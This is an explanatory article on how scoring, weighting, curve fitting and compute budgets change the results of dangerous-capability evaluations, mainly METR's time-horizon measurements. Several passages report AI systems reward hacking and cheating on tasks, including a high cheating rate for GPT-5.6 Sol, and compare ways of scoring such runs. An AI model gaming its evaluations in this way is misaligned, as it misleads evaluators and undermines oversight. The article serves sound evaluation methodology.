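# How much the conclusions of dangerous-capability assessments depend on modelling choices, and how to test it

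## How an assessment gets from test runs to a conclusion

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether an AI system can do things that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or copying itself beyond human control. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations carry out these assessments. They run the AI system on a set of tasks, fit a statistical model (equations with a few adjustable constants) to the results, and publish a headline conclusion. The conclusion may be a number, or a verdict on whether the AI system has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator has said the system needs further safeguards.

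Most of the steps between test runs and a conclusion involve modelling choices, which are decisions that another competent analyst could have made differently about how to score, select, weight, fit or summarise the data. One complete set of these choices is called a specification, and each specification yields one result. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much the result changes when the choices change.

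METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, releases the analysis code and data for its assessment, so outsiders can follow the steps. The assessment measures an AI system's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a statistical model predicts the system will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the model predicts success 80% of the time. Neither figure measures how long an AI system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

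### Tasks, scores and weights

Assessors first choose the tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170, mostly in software and machine learning. They include identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and writing custom code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for which tasks to include. The suite has since changed again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant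 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

Each task then needs a length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and one in 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is 5. In a post on common misreadings of its work, METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25% longer. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them would lengthen the tasks further. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of task lengths rest on an expert's estimate instead of a measured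 time. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had human timings for only five.

Next, METR tries the AI system on a small separate set of tasks and picks a scaffold, the software that gives the system its tools and manages its steps. It then runs the system six times on each task, limiting the time and the amount of text the system may process in each run. Some runs pass the automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, which testers call reward hacking. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to re-score them. The data used in the next stage therefore depends on how strict the reviewers are.

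METR must also convert the scores to passes and fails, because the curve it fits takes only those two values. The machine-learning research tasks in the suite have a fixed length of eight hours, and their pass mark is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. A run that falls just short of that mark counts the same as one that produced nothing. Open-ended tasks need a different kind of scoring. In one part of the November update, METR researchers judged new evaluations that AI systems had designed and found none of them useful.

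The next step is to weight the tasks. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and a family with many members would dominate a simple count. METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, though an analyst could also argue for weighting all tasks equally or all families equally. In a family of 16, each task weighs 1/4, so the whole family weighs 4, compared with 1 for a task that stands alone. The family would weigh 16 if all tasks had equal weight, and 1 if all families did.

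### The curve and the number read off it

To turn weighted passes and fails into a horizon, METR assumes that success becomes less likely along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the probability p that an AI system succeeds at a task of human length t as the logistic function of β(log h − log t), which written out is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

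The constant h sets where the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply it falls. The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, separately for each AI system. It does this by maximising the weighted sum of S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p) over all tasks, where S is the share of a task's runs that passed.

Reading off a horizon means running the formula backwards. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so the task length at which success has probability p is

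t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is simply h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, and β begins to matter. Take h = 12 hours, close to the 11 hours 59 minutes that METR reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. With β = 0.8 and the same h, it is about 2 hours 7 minutes. The two curves cross at 12 hours and differ on either side:

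| Human length of task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 39.8% | 36.5% |

(These values of β go with natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian work in base 2, where the same slope comes out 0.69 times as large.)

The success rate at which one reads the curve is a modelling choice that can change the horizon several-fold. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes (β) between about 0.77 and 1. At β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is ten times shorter. The 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure, because two constants determine the whole curve. METR points out that an AI system's 80% horizon can fall when the system improves on very hard tasks, because the better results on those tasks flatten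 the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

The S-shape is itself a choice, and Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon without it. Their success curve is the average success rate at each task length over some population of tasks, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that average passes through one half. The logistic formula is one way to estimate this horizon from a limited suite of tasks, and another formula could give a different estimate from the same runs.

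The last stage compares the number with a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this stage mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate, and check whether it reaches the threshold. Because tests can miss dangers, the estimate is a lower bound. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, and the AI system is a distance d above the threshold, the chance of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is 1 − e^(−rd). With r = 2 and d = 0.5, that chance is about 63%, so more than a third of such assessments would wrongly report that the system was still below the threshold. Using the highest detected level is also a modelling choice, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, and an estimate based on the median would behave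 differently.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, shows how close an estimate and a threshold can be. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its central estimate is that the capabilities of Anthropic's AI systems have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the result meant that Anthropic had probably already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If a threshold lies anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8, the verdict could depend on a single modelling choice. Outsiders can hardly test this assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that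 METR found most informative.

### What a confidence interval covers

METR attaches a 95% confidence interval to each horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the 228-task suite, the estimate is 320 minutes and the interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculates the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and then test runs within each task, in the same way. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this procedure 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

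Each of the 10,000 repetitions draws a different sample of families, tasks and runs, but the specification stays fixed, including the human times, pass marks, weighting rule and logistic shape. The interval therefore measures sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks, runs or people. If the logistic shape pushes the horizon too high, it does so in every repetition, and the interval is centred on a value that is too high.

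Suppose two curve shapes are both defensible, meaning that each answers the question asked and the evidence rules out neither. One gives a horizon of 12 hours and the other gives 8, each with a sampling error of a factor of two in either direction. The first analyst reports 6 to 24 hours, and the second reports 4 to 16. A reader with no reason to prefer either curve should consider a range of roughly 4 to 24 hours, which neither analyst reported. Each estimate falls inside the other's interval, as METR found for most of the alternatives it tried on its own data. The shift between curves is therefore smaller than the sampling error, but neither interval accounts for it.

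Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so making the suite a hundred times larger would reduce the factor of two to about 1.07. The first analyst would then report 11.2 to 12.9 hours and the second 7.5 to 8.6. Both ranges look very precise, but they don't overlap. The extra data may well be enough to reject one of the curves, but that takes a separate check, which the bootstrap does not perform.

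Some omissions from the intervals are easy to repair. In the LessWrong reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) let the human times vary instead of treating them as exactly known, which widened the intervals by only 14%. But this method covers random errors, which partly cancel across tasks. When ErnestScribbler assumed that all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3. Resampling cannot reveal an error of that kind. The intervals also did not reflect a mistake in METR's fitting procedure, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

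### Stock assessments, the closest comparison

Like dangerous-capability assessment, fisheries science goes from noisy data to a single number to an action, and it has far more practice at doing so. A stock is a group of fish of one species that live in the same area and mix enough to breed. A stock assessment is a statistical model that estimates the stock's size and condition from catches, surveys and samples. NOAA Fisheries' *Understanding Population Assessments* divides the data into two types: data from the fishing fleet, either reported or sampled, such as landings, discards and fishing effort, and data that scientists collect on their own survey voyages. Scientists can't count all the fish, so they use the model to find the population history (how many fish there were before fishing began, how many young arrived each year, how many died) that best accounts for all these data together.

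Managers judge the result against reference points, which are levels of fish biomass or fishing pressure. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the ones in American law. These are based on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch that a stock can support over the long term under prevailing conditions. Overfishing is taking place when the rate of fishing is above one reference point, and a stock counts as overfished when its biomass is below another. A stock can therefore be overfished because of what happened years ago, even if the present fleet is fishing lightly.

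Scientists then apply the threshold rate of fishing to the estimated abundance to get the overfishing limit, a quantity of fish per year. A regional council adopts a lower figure that allows for scientific uncertainty, and the annual catch limit may not exceed it. Congress made annual catch limits compulsory in 2006, according to a primer from the Center for American Progress. As an invented example, if an assessment estimates a stock at 50,000 tonnes and the threshold rate corresponds to catching a fifth of it each year, the overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes. With a 10% margin for uncertainty, the fleet may land 9,000 tonnes. If a different model specification uses the same data but estimates the same stock at 40,000 tonnes, the fleet may land only 7,200.

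Swings of this size occur in real assessments. Francis's *Data weighting in statistical fisheries stock assessment models* describes a New Zealand assessment that combined survey estimates of abundance with the ages of fish in the catch. The survey data fitted best if the stock had weighed 42,000 tonnes before fishing began, and the age data fitted best at 80,000. The estimate could fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much weight the analyst gave each dataset. Estimates of current biomass could range from 44% to 57% of the unfished level, so if the reference point had been 50%, say, the stock would have passed under some defensible weightings and failed under others. Francis adds that the weights also change the confidence intervals.

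Estimating a time horizon closely resembles assessing a fish stock. METR also combines different kinds of data. Its suite includes 66 very short tasks, 157 longer ones and five research problems, and it uses both measured and estimated human completion times. Like a stock assessment, it produces a single figure that others will compare with a threshold. The two differ in two ways, however. Catch limits are legally binding, whereas developers have mostly set their own capability thresholds. A trawl survey also samples a real population of fish, even if patchily, while METR says the population of tasks behind its suite is not well defined. AI analysts therefore have more freedom in choosing what to sample, before they fit a curve or set any weights.

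## Listing the choices and deciding which are open

A sensitivity analysis starts with a list of every modelling choice in the assessment. The analyst should write it before seeing how each choice affects the result, because it is hard to judge a scoring rule on its merits after learning that it keeps an AI system under a threshold. Without such a list, psychologists often process their data in one of many reasonable ways and present the result as the only analysis they would ever have done, as Steegen et al. (2016) describe in *Increasing Transparency*. In the paper's examples, psychologists split a continuous measurement into categories at an arbitrary point, much as METR turns scores into passes and fails. They also choose among several sensible guidelines for excluding data, as AI testers must when a run looks suspicious.

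The easiest way to make the list is to follow the data through the assessment: tasks, human times, scaffold, limits on each run, scoring, weights, curve, and the success rate at which the analyst reads the curve. Each entry should give the option the assessors used, the options another competent analyst might have used, and any reason for preferring one. It helps to read the code as well as the written method. For instance, the regularisation error that METR corrected in March 2026 was in its code.

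### Sorting the alternatives

Some alternatives on the list will answer a different question, and others will be errors or plainly worse ways to answer the original one. Only the options that answer the original question about equally well can show how much the headline conclusion depends on arbitrary choices.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) gives psychologists a way to sort analysis decisions into three types. A decision is Type E, for equivalence, if the alternatives measure the thing of interest equally well, estimate the same quantity, and do so with similar precision. Those alternatives belong in the same range of results. A decision is Type N, for nonequivalence, if the alternatives differ and the analyst can say which is better justified. Type N also covers alternatives that are errors, which the analyst leaves out, and alternatives that answer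 a different question, which get their own analysis if the question is worth asking. A decision is Type U, for uncertainty, if the analyst has no good grounds for expecting equivalence, or suspects a difference but can't say which option is better. The analyst should then run the alternatives separately and show the results side by side.

Del Giudice and Gangestad tested the effect of sorting by simulating data for 300 patients, with the direct effect of inflammation on depression set to 0.20 on a standardised scale. Four blood markers measured inflammation, one of them badly. An analyst who treats every option as arbitrary has 19 ways to use the markers, 16 combinations of other variables to adjust for and 4 rules for outliers, which makes 1,216 specifications. The estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, so a reader would have concluded that inflammation had almost no effect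 on depression.

Sorting removed about 99% of these specifications. A combination of markers is more accurate than a single one, extreme laboratory values need some treatment, and the assumed causes settle most of the adjustments. Two marker combinations and three outlier rules survived, which makes six specifications, and all six estimates fell between 0.14 and 0.16. (They fall short of 0.20 because the markers are imperfect.)

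The decision whether to adjust for fatigue stayed open. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, and adjusting for a shared effect distorts the estimated link between its causes. But an analyst who believed that fatigue causes depression would adjust for it, and these data could not show which belief was right. With the adjustment, the six estimates ran from −0.04 to 0.01. A good report would give the estimates with and without the adjustment separately and state the belief behind each set, because a single range of −0.04 to 0.16 would hide that the conclusion depends on whether the analyst adjusts for fatigue.

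If the analyst hasn't separated the better options from the worse ones, the range of results has no clear meaning. Its ends depend on the worst option anyone listed, and its median depends on how many variants of each option the analyst included. Good specifications also quickly become rare as decisions and options are added. If an assessment involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is better in each case, only one specification in 32 gets all five right. With three options each, only one in 243 does.

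Sorting gives the analyst power over the result, since calling an awkward alternative an error removes it from the range. As a safeguard, Del Giudice and Gangestad say analysts must justify each classification in detail, with evidence or theory. They had a stake themselves, because one of the studies they criticise for mixing unlike specifications was a commentary on a paper they had both co-written, and the commentary reported no robust evidence for the effect in dispute. Their criticism may well be correct, but they made it after seeing the results, which analysts can avoid by sorting in advance.

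### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system from OpenAI, in which a single entry on the list changed the 50% horizon at least 24-fold. METR had run the system on its 228-task suite with a ReAct scaffold, in which an AI system alternates between reasoning and taking actions. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public AI system it had evaluated with that scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if it involves reward hacking or a method that the task forbids. An analyst can treat such runs in three ways:

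| Cheating runs | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | How long are the tasks that the AI system completes within the rules half the time? |
| Drop | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How long are the tasks that it completes half the time in runs where it does not cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing score half the time, by any means? |

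METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This suits readers who want to know what work they can rely on the AI system to do properly. But it may underestimate the system's ability, because a run in which the system cheated gives little evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate ability, because it credits the system for a result that came from a flaw in the test.

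Dropping the runs in which an AI system cheated is fair only if the remaining runs are typical of how the dropped ones would have gone without cheating. If the system cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will mostly be ones that were going well, and the estimated horizon will be too high.

An invented example shows why the rule for scoring cheating has so much effect. Suppose an AI system makes six runs at a 16-hour task, cheats in four, and honestly passes one and fails one. Its success rate is 1/6 if cheating runs count as failures, 1/2 if they are excluded, and 5/6 if they count as successes. If this task alone fixed the curve, with a slope β of 0.8, the corresponding time horizons would be 2.1, 16 and 120 hours. METR's full suite also has many tasks on which the rule makes no difference, so the curve shifts less.

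Dropping runs also makes the estimate less precise. When METR did this, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. A run gives the most information about where the curve crosses 50% when its outcome is uncertain. For the logistic curve, the information that one run gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. That product is 0.25 at the horizon and about 0.019 for a one-minute task with a 98.1% chance of success, so one run near the horizon gives as much information as about 13 runs on the short task. Without the long tasks, the analyst must extrapolate from tasks that the AI system nearly always completes. METR's interval for this rule therefore stretches from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise the same loss of precision in a set of 9,216 meta-analyses comparing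 two drugs, where the number of studies included ranged from 5 to 42 depending on the inclusion criteria.

Under this classification, the scoring rule is a Type N decision, because each of the three horizons is the answer to a different question. The range "between 11 and 270 hours" therefore describes the uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol poorly. The analyst should choose one question and then vary the choices that remain open, above all how strictly reviewers judge whether a run was cheating. That choice is open because two careful reviewers could disagree about a borderline run while trying to answer the same question.

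METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. The highest figure was far outside the range in which METR trusts its task suite, and the middle one was based on too little data. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often an AI system cheats, so the measured horizon could change even if the system's abilities stayed the same.

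METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is sensible when the main measurement fails, but the evidence is weaker than a sound horizon estimate would have been, because the developer supplied the scores and the argument from the trend holds only if the new system is not exceptional, which is part of what an evaluation is supposed to test.

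### Answer format and scaffold

Testers make some influential choices before they have any answers to score. Gringras (2026) studied two of them in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the answer format and the scaffold. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), so the effect sizes may not carry over to dangerous capabilities.

For the format experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five AI systems in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each system answered each version once directly and once through a simple scaffold that asked the full question three times and combined the answers. This gave 4,400 records.

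| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The ranking also changed with the format. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended form, Opus 4.6 came first, with 75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2. However, the scoring method changed too. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another AI system judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of format.

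The scaffold experiment was larger, with 60,112 scored answers from six AI systems. The systems gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% with a ReAct scaffold, and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second copy of the system criticised the first answer. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, has the system answer each part separately and then combines the answers, lowered the rate to 68.6%. Some changes within these pooled figures were much larger. With map-reduce, resistance to sycophancy fell by 16.8 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Meta's Llama 4.

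Gringras found that part of the drop was a side effect of splitting the questions, because the calls that handled the separate parts almost never contained the multiple-choice options. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of five AI systems, and none of it for Llama 4. A scaffold that removes the options is an error if an analyst wants to know how an AI system answers multiple-choice questions, but it is the right set-up to test if a company is about to deploy that same scaffold. The same alternative can fall into different groups depending on the question the assessment is meant to answer, so the analyst needs to write that question down before sorting the list.

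A smaller choice, and one that is easy to overlook, is how to extract the answer from the AI system's output. In the cybersecurity evaluation *CT0* (2026), one AI system scored 4 out of 171 when the software took the first match in each transcript as the answer, and 9 when it took the last line marked as an answer in the same transcripts. The first rule grades the wrong text if a system mentions a tentative answer before its final one, so using that rule looks like an error to fix rather than a choice to vary. In a post about his study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras says that official American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same AI system in late 2024 and got different scores. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers and to their token limits.

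### Computing budget per attempt

Tokens are the short pieces of text that an AI system reads and writes, and testers usually cap how many it may use in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much the cap matters in cybersecurity. It covers ten AI systems released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each system made five attempts at each of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, which involve breaking into a practice target to retrieve a hidden string. The cap was 50 million tokens per attempt, and the system received feedback on whether each string it submitted was correct. All ten success rates were still rising at the cap, by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

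According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The effect on time horizons is larger still. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the leading AI systems an 80% cyber horizon of roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. The higher cap also makes the trend across systems released over the past year about 60% steeper. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first, and the fitted curve treats the interrupted attempts as failures. No AI system completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours with less than 30 million tokens.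 However, AISI had earlier given 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones.

Token budgets matter much less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues ran six AI systems on five further tests. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on difficult mathematics, though the gain varied widely between systems. Nearly doubling an already generous cap added 0.3 points on a software-engineering test, and a far larger increase added 0.3 points on a medical one. An analyst therefore can't assume that a cap high enough for one field is high enough for another.

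McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at low budgets show what a poorly resourced attacker could do, and results at high budgets what a well-resourced one could. For cyber tasks, though, even ordinary criminals can afford a high budget, because AISI's attempts under the 50-million-token cap cost about $10 each on average and less than $60 at most. Few decision-makers would therefore ask what an attacker limited to 2.5 million tokens could do. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost an assessor about $3,550 per AI system. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, the result is a lower bound.

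### Fixing the list in advance

Once the analyst has sorted the list, the next step is to deposit a dated copy before testing begins. Clinical researchers do this routinely and call it pre-registration. *CT0* used a lighter version, with a protocol that froze the token budget, prompts, thresholds, random seeds and digital fingerprints of the input files before the test requests were sent.

Gringras's study is an example of a fuller version. The registered plan listed 29 analytic choices, the main hypotheses, and a margin of two percentage points within which Gringras would call two set-ups equivalent. Because the margin was on record, Gringras could claim that the ReAct and critic scaffolds were equivalent to direct questioning overall, a stronger claim than finding no difference. The plan also recorded a prediction that scaffolds would have no effect on truthfulness scores, which proved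 wrong when map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points.

The study departed from its registered plan in several ways. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall about AI, so Gringras had to add a new set. A configuration error halved the planned output limit for the scaffolds. Gringras also replaced the registered statistical model and ran far fewer specifications than planned (18 in the main analysis and 384 in an exploratory one, instead of 1,000 to 2,000). The paper records each of these changes but leaves readers to judge which ones matter. The reported results also changed between versions, despite the registration. Gringras's earlier post put the multiple-choice score for avoiding bias at 83.0%, while the October 2026 version of the paper has 94.3%. The gap between formats shrank from 16.2 points to 4.8.

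Del Giudice and Gangestad note that pre-registration limits cherry-picking but does not guarantee that the registered specification is representative or robust. For example, METR's rule for cheating was already standard when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR can't have picked it to get 11.3 hours, but the figure still wasn't robust.

### Hiding the result while choosing

Analysts can't plan for everything, so they will have to make some decisions after the data are in. Blind analysis, which physicists use to keep their expectations from influencing a measurement, lets analysts make those decisions without seeing the headline result.

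Blinding in an AI assessment can begin with the scoring. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and the AI system's identity from responses before a judge scored them. Only 19.3% of answers needed this, because software scored the rest by a fixed rule. Reviewers of suspected cheating could also work without knowing which AI system produced a run or how their decision would change its horizon. The blinding would be imperfect, because a long transcript often reveals which system wrote it.

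Analysts can also fit the curve blind if a colleague first multiplies all the human task times by a secret number. The logistic formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length, so this multiplies the fitted horizon by the same number and leaves the slope and the quality of the fit unchanged. With a secret factor of 1.7, a horizon of 11.3 hours would appear as 19.2 hours. The analysts can then examine the fit closely without learning which side of a threshold the AI system is on. If every specification used the same factor, they would still see which choices raise or lower the horizon, so the colleague should use a new factor for each one.

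Blinding requires a second person to hold the key, and it takes time that an assessor may not have before a release. Analysts who can't see the result also won't notice if it is absurd. Gringras found a bug in the answer-extraction software that had produced a false gap of 48 points by reading raw responses next to their scores. Blinded analysts need to keep checking individual runs this way, and to agree beforehand on what they will do if the unblinded result exposes a mistake. Analysts usually correct the mistake and publish the figures from before and after.

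Analysts can get part of the benefit without concealing anything. When Del Giudice and Gangestad were deciding whether to keep the weakest blood marker, they checked how well it agreed with the other markers and with a related gene, and ignored its link with depression, the result they cared about. An analyst choosing between two ways of timing human experts could likewise compare how consistent the times are under each, and ignore how the choice affects the AI system's time horizon.

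## Changing one choice at a time

The simplest way to find out which open choices matter is to change them one at a time, which statisticians call one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst starts from a base specification, usually the one the assessors published, and checks that the data and code reproduce the published headline result. The analyst then changes one element, such as the curve, refits the statistical model, records the new headline result, and restores the original element before moving to the next. For ten choices with two options each, this takes 11 fits, including the base, while running every combination would take 1,024.

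Recording each result as a ratio to the base helps because time horizons run from seconds to many hours. A two-hour loss is small for a 40-hour horizon but large for a three-hour one.

In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR ran a check of this kind on METR's own time horizons. Most of the detailed results are for Claude Opus 4.6, which Barry chose because it had the longest 50% horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes in the base specification. Few tasks in the suite are that long, so the data constrain its curve less and the modelling choices affect it more. The percentages below are therefore near the worst case for the AI systems METR had measured by then. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using.

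### An error in the base

A base specification can contain mistakes, and the analyst should correct them before varying anything. Until March 2026, METR's program did not fit the curve that METR had described. It should have chosen h (the 50% horizon) and β (the slope) to maximise L, the weighted log-likelihood. According to METR, it instead maximised

10 × L − β².

The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. METR's code still contains the penalty but now multiplies L by 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

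The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong AI systems and lowered those of weak ones. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong system's horizon, and the system passes most of them. A flatter curve with the same horizon would predict too many failures on those tasks, so the program raises the horizon until the predictions match the results again. For a weak system, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve would predict too many successes and the program lowers the horizon.

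Suppose that all the informative tasks take an hour and a strong system passes 88% of them. Its fitted horizon is 12 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 17 hours with a slope of 0.7. A weak system that passes 12% of the same tasks gets a horizon of 5 minutes with the steeper slope and 3.5 minutes with the flatter one. Real shifts are smaller, because a real suite has tasks of many lengths. If a system's horizon is in the middle of the suite, a flatter slope pushes the estimate up on the shorter tasks and down on the longer ones, and the two effects largely cancel.

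The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons, more so for earlier systems. In the sorting described above, the penalty is an error, so the uncorrected values should not count towards the range of defensible results. Barry considered a penalty that pulls each slope towards the average slope across systems, which is easier to justify than one that pulls it towards zero.

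### Failures on very easy tasks

Failures on short tasks can also flatten the fitted curve. The logistic curve quickly approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8, the curve predicts a 1.8% chance of failure on a five-minute task, so a failure on that task contributes log 0.018, or −3.99, to the log-likelihood. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted chance of failure is 4.8% and the same failure contributes −3.03.

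The flatter curve therefore gains 0.96 from a single failure on a five-minute run and loses only 0.031 from each success, so these runs favour it if the system fails more than about one in 32 of them. The longest tasks in the suite offer little evidence against the flatter curve, because none is longer than 30 hours.

Barry measured the effect by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. These changes imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Opus 4.6 was the only AI system whose 50% horizon fell substantially.

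The 9-hour figure shows that about a quarter of the 12-hour horizon depends on how the logistic curve fits a few failures on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. Those failures are probably on tasks that take a few minutes, because dropping the 66 shortest tasks, most of which take seconds, changes the horizons by less than 10%. The 9-hour figure should not be reported as an alternative estimate, because it comes from results that did not occur.

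### Fitting a different curve

Curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks are a more natural remedy, and METR's check included eleven alternatives to the standard fit. One gives all AI systems the same slope. Another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%. Two minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, which reduces the influence of surprising results. With squared errors, a failure where the curve predicted 98.2% success counts about four times as much as one where it predicted 50%. In the standard fit, it counts nearly six times as much. Some alternatives use no formula and average the success rates of tasks with similar lengths.

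For recent AI systems, the reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The horizons move in opposite directions because most of the alternatives fall more steeply than the standard curve between the 80% and 50% points. An assessor who reported only one horizon would misrepresent the effect of changing the curve.

Barry spent little time on each alternative and warns that some may contain mistakes, so the most extreme results are the least trustworthy. But there is no special reason to trust the standard curve either, since at least one alternative was better at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit.

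The same change can matter much less for a different headline result. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026), a self-published analysis of 18 AI systems, replaced the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which allows any shape as long as success never increases with task length. The doubling time of the 50% horizon rose from 121 to 130 days, or about 7%. If a change in method multiplied every system's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Analysts should therefore record how a change affects the particular conclusion readers will use.

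### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public: one of the 66 shortest, 28 of the 157 longer ones, and all five machine-learning research problems. A developer could have trained an AI system on them, deliberately or by accident, which is a good reason to calculate the horizon from the private tasks alone. METR found that excluding the public tasks changed most 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10% in either direction, but reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

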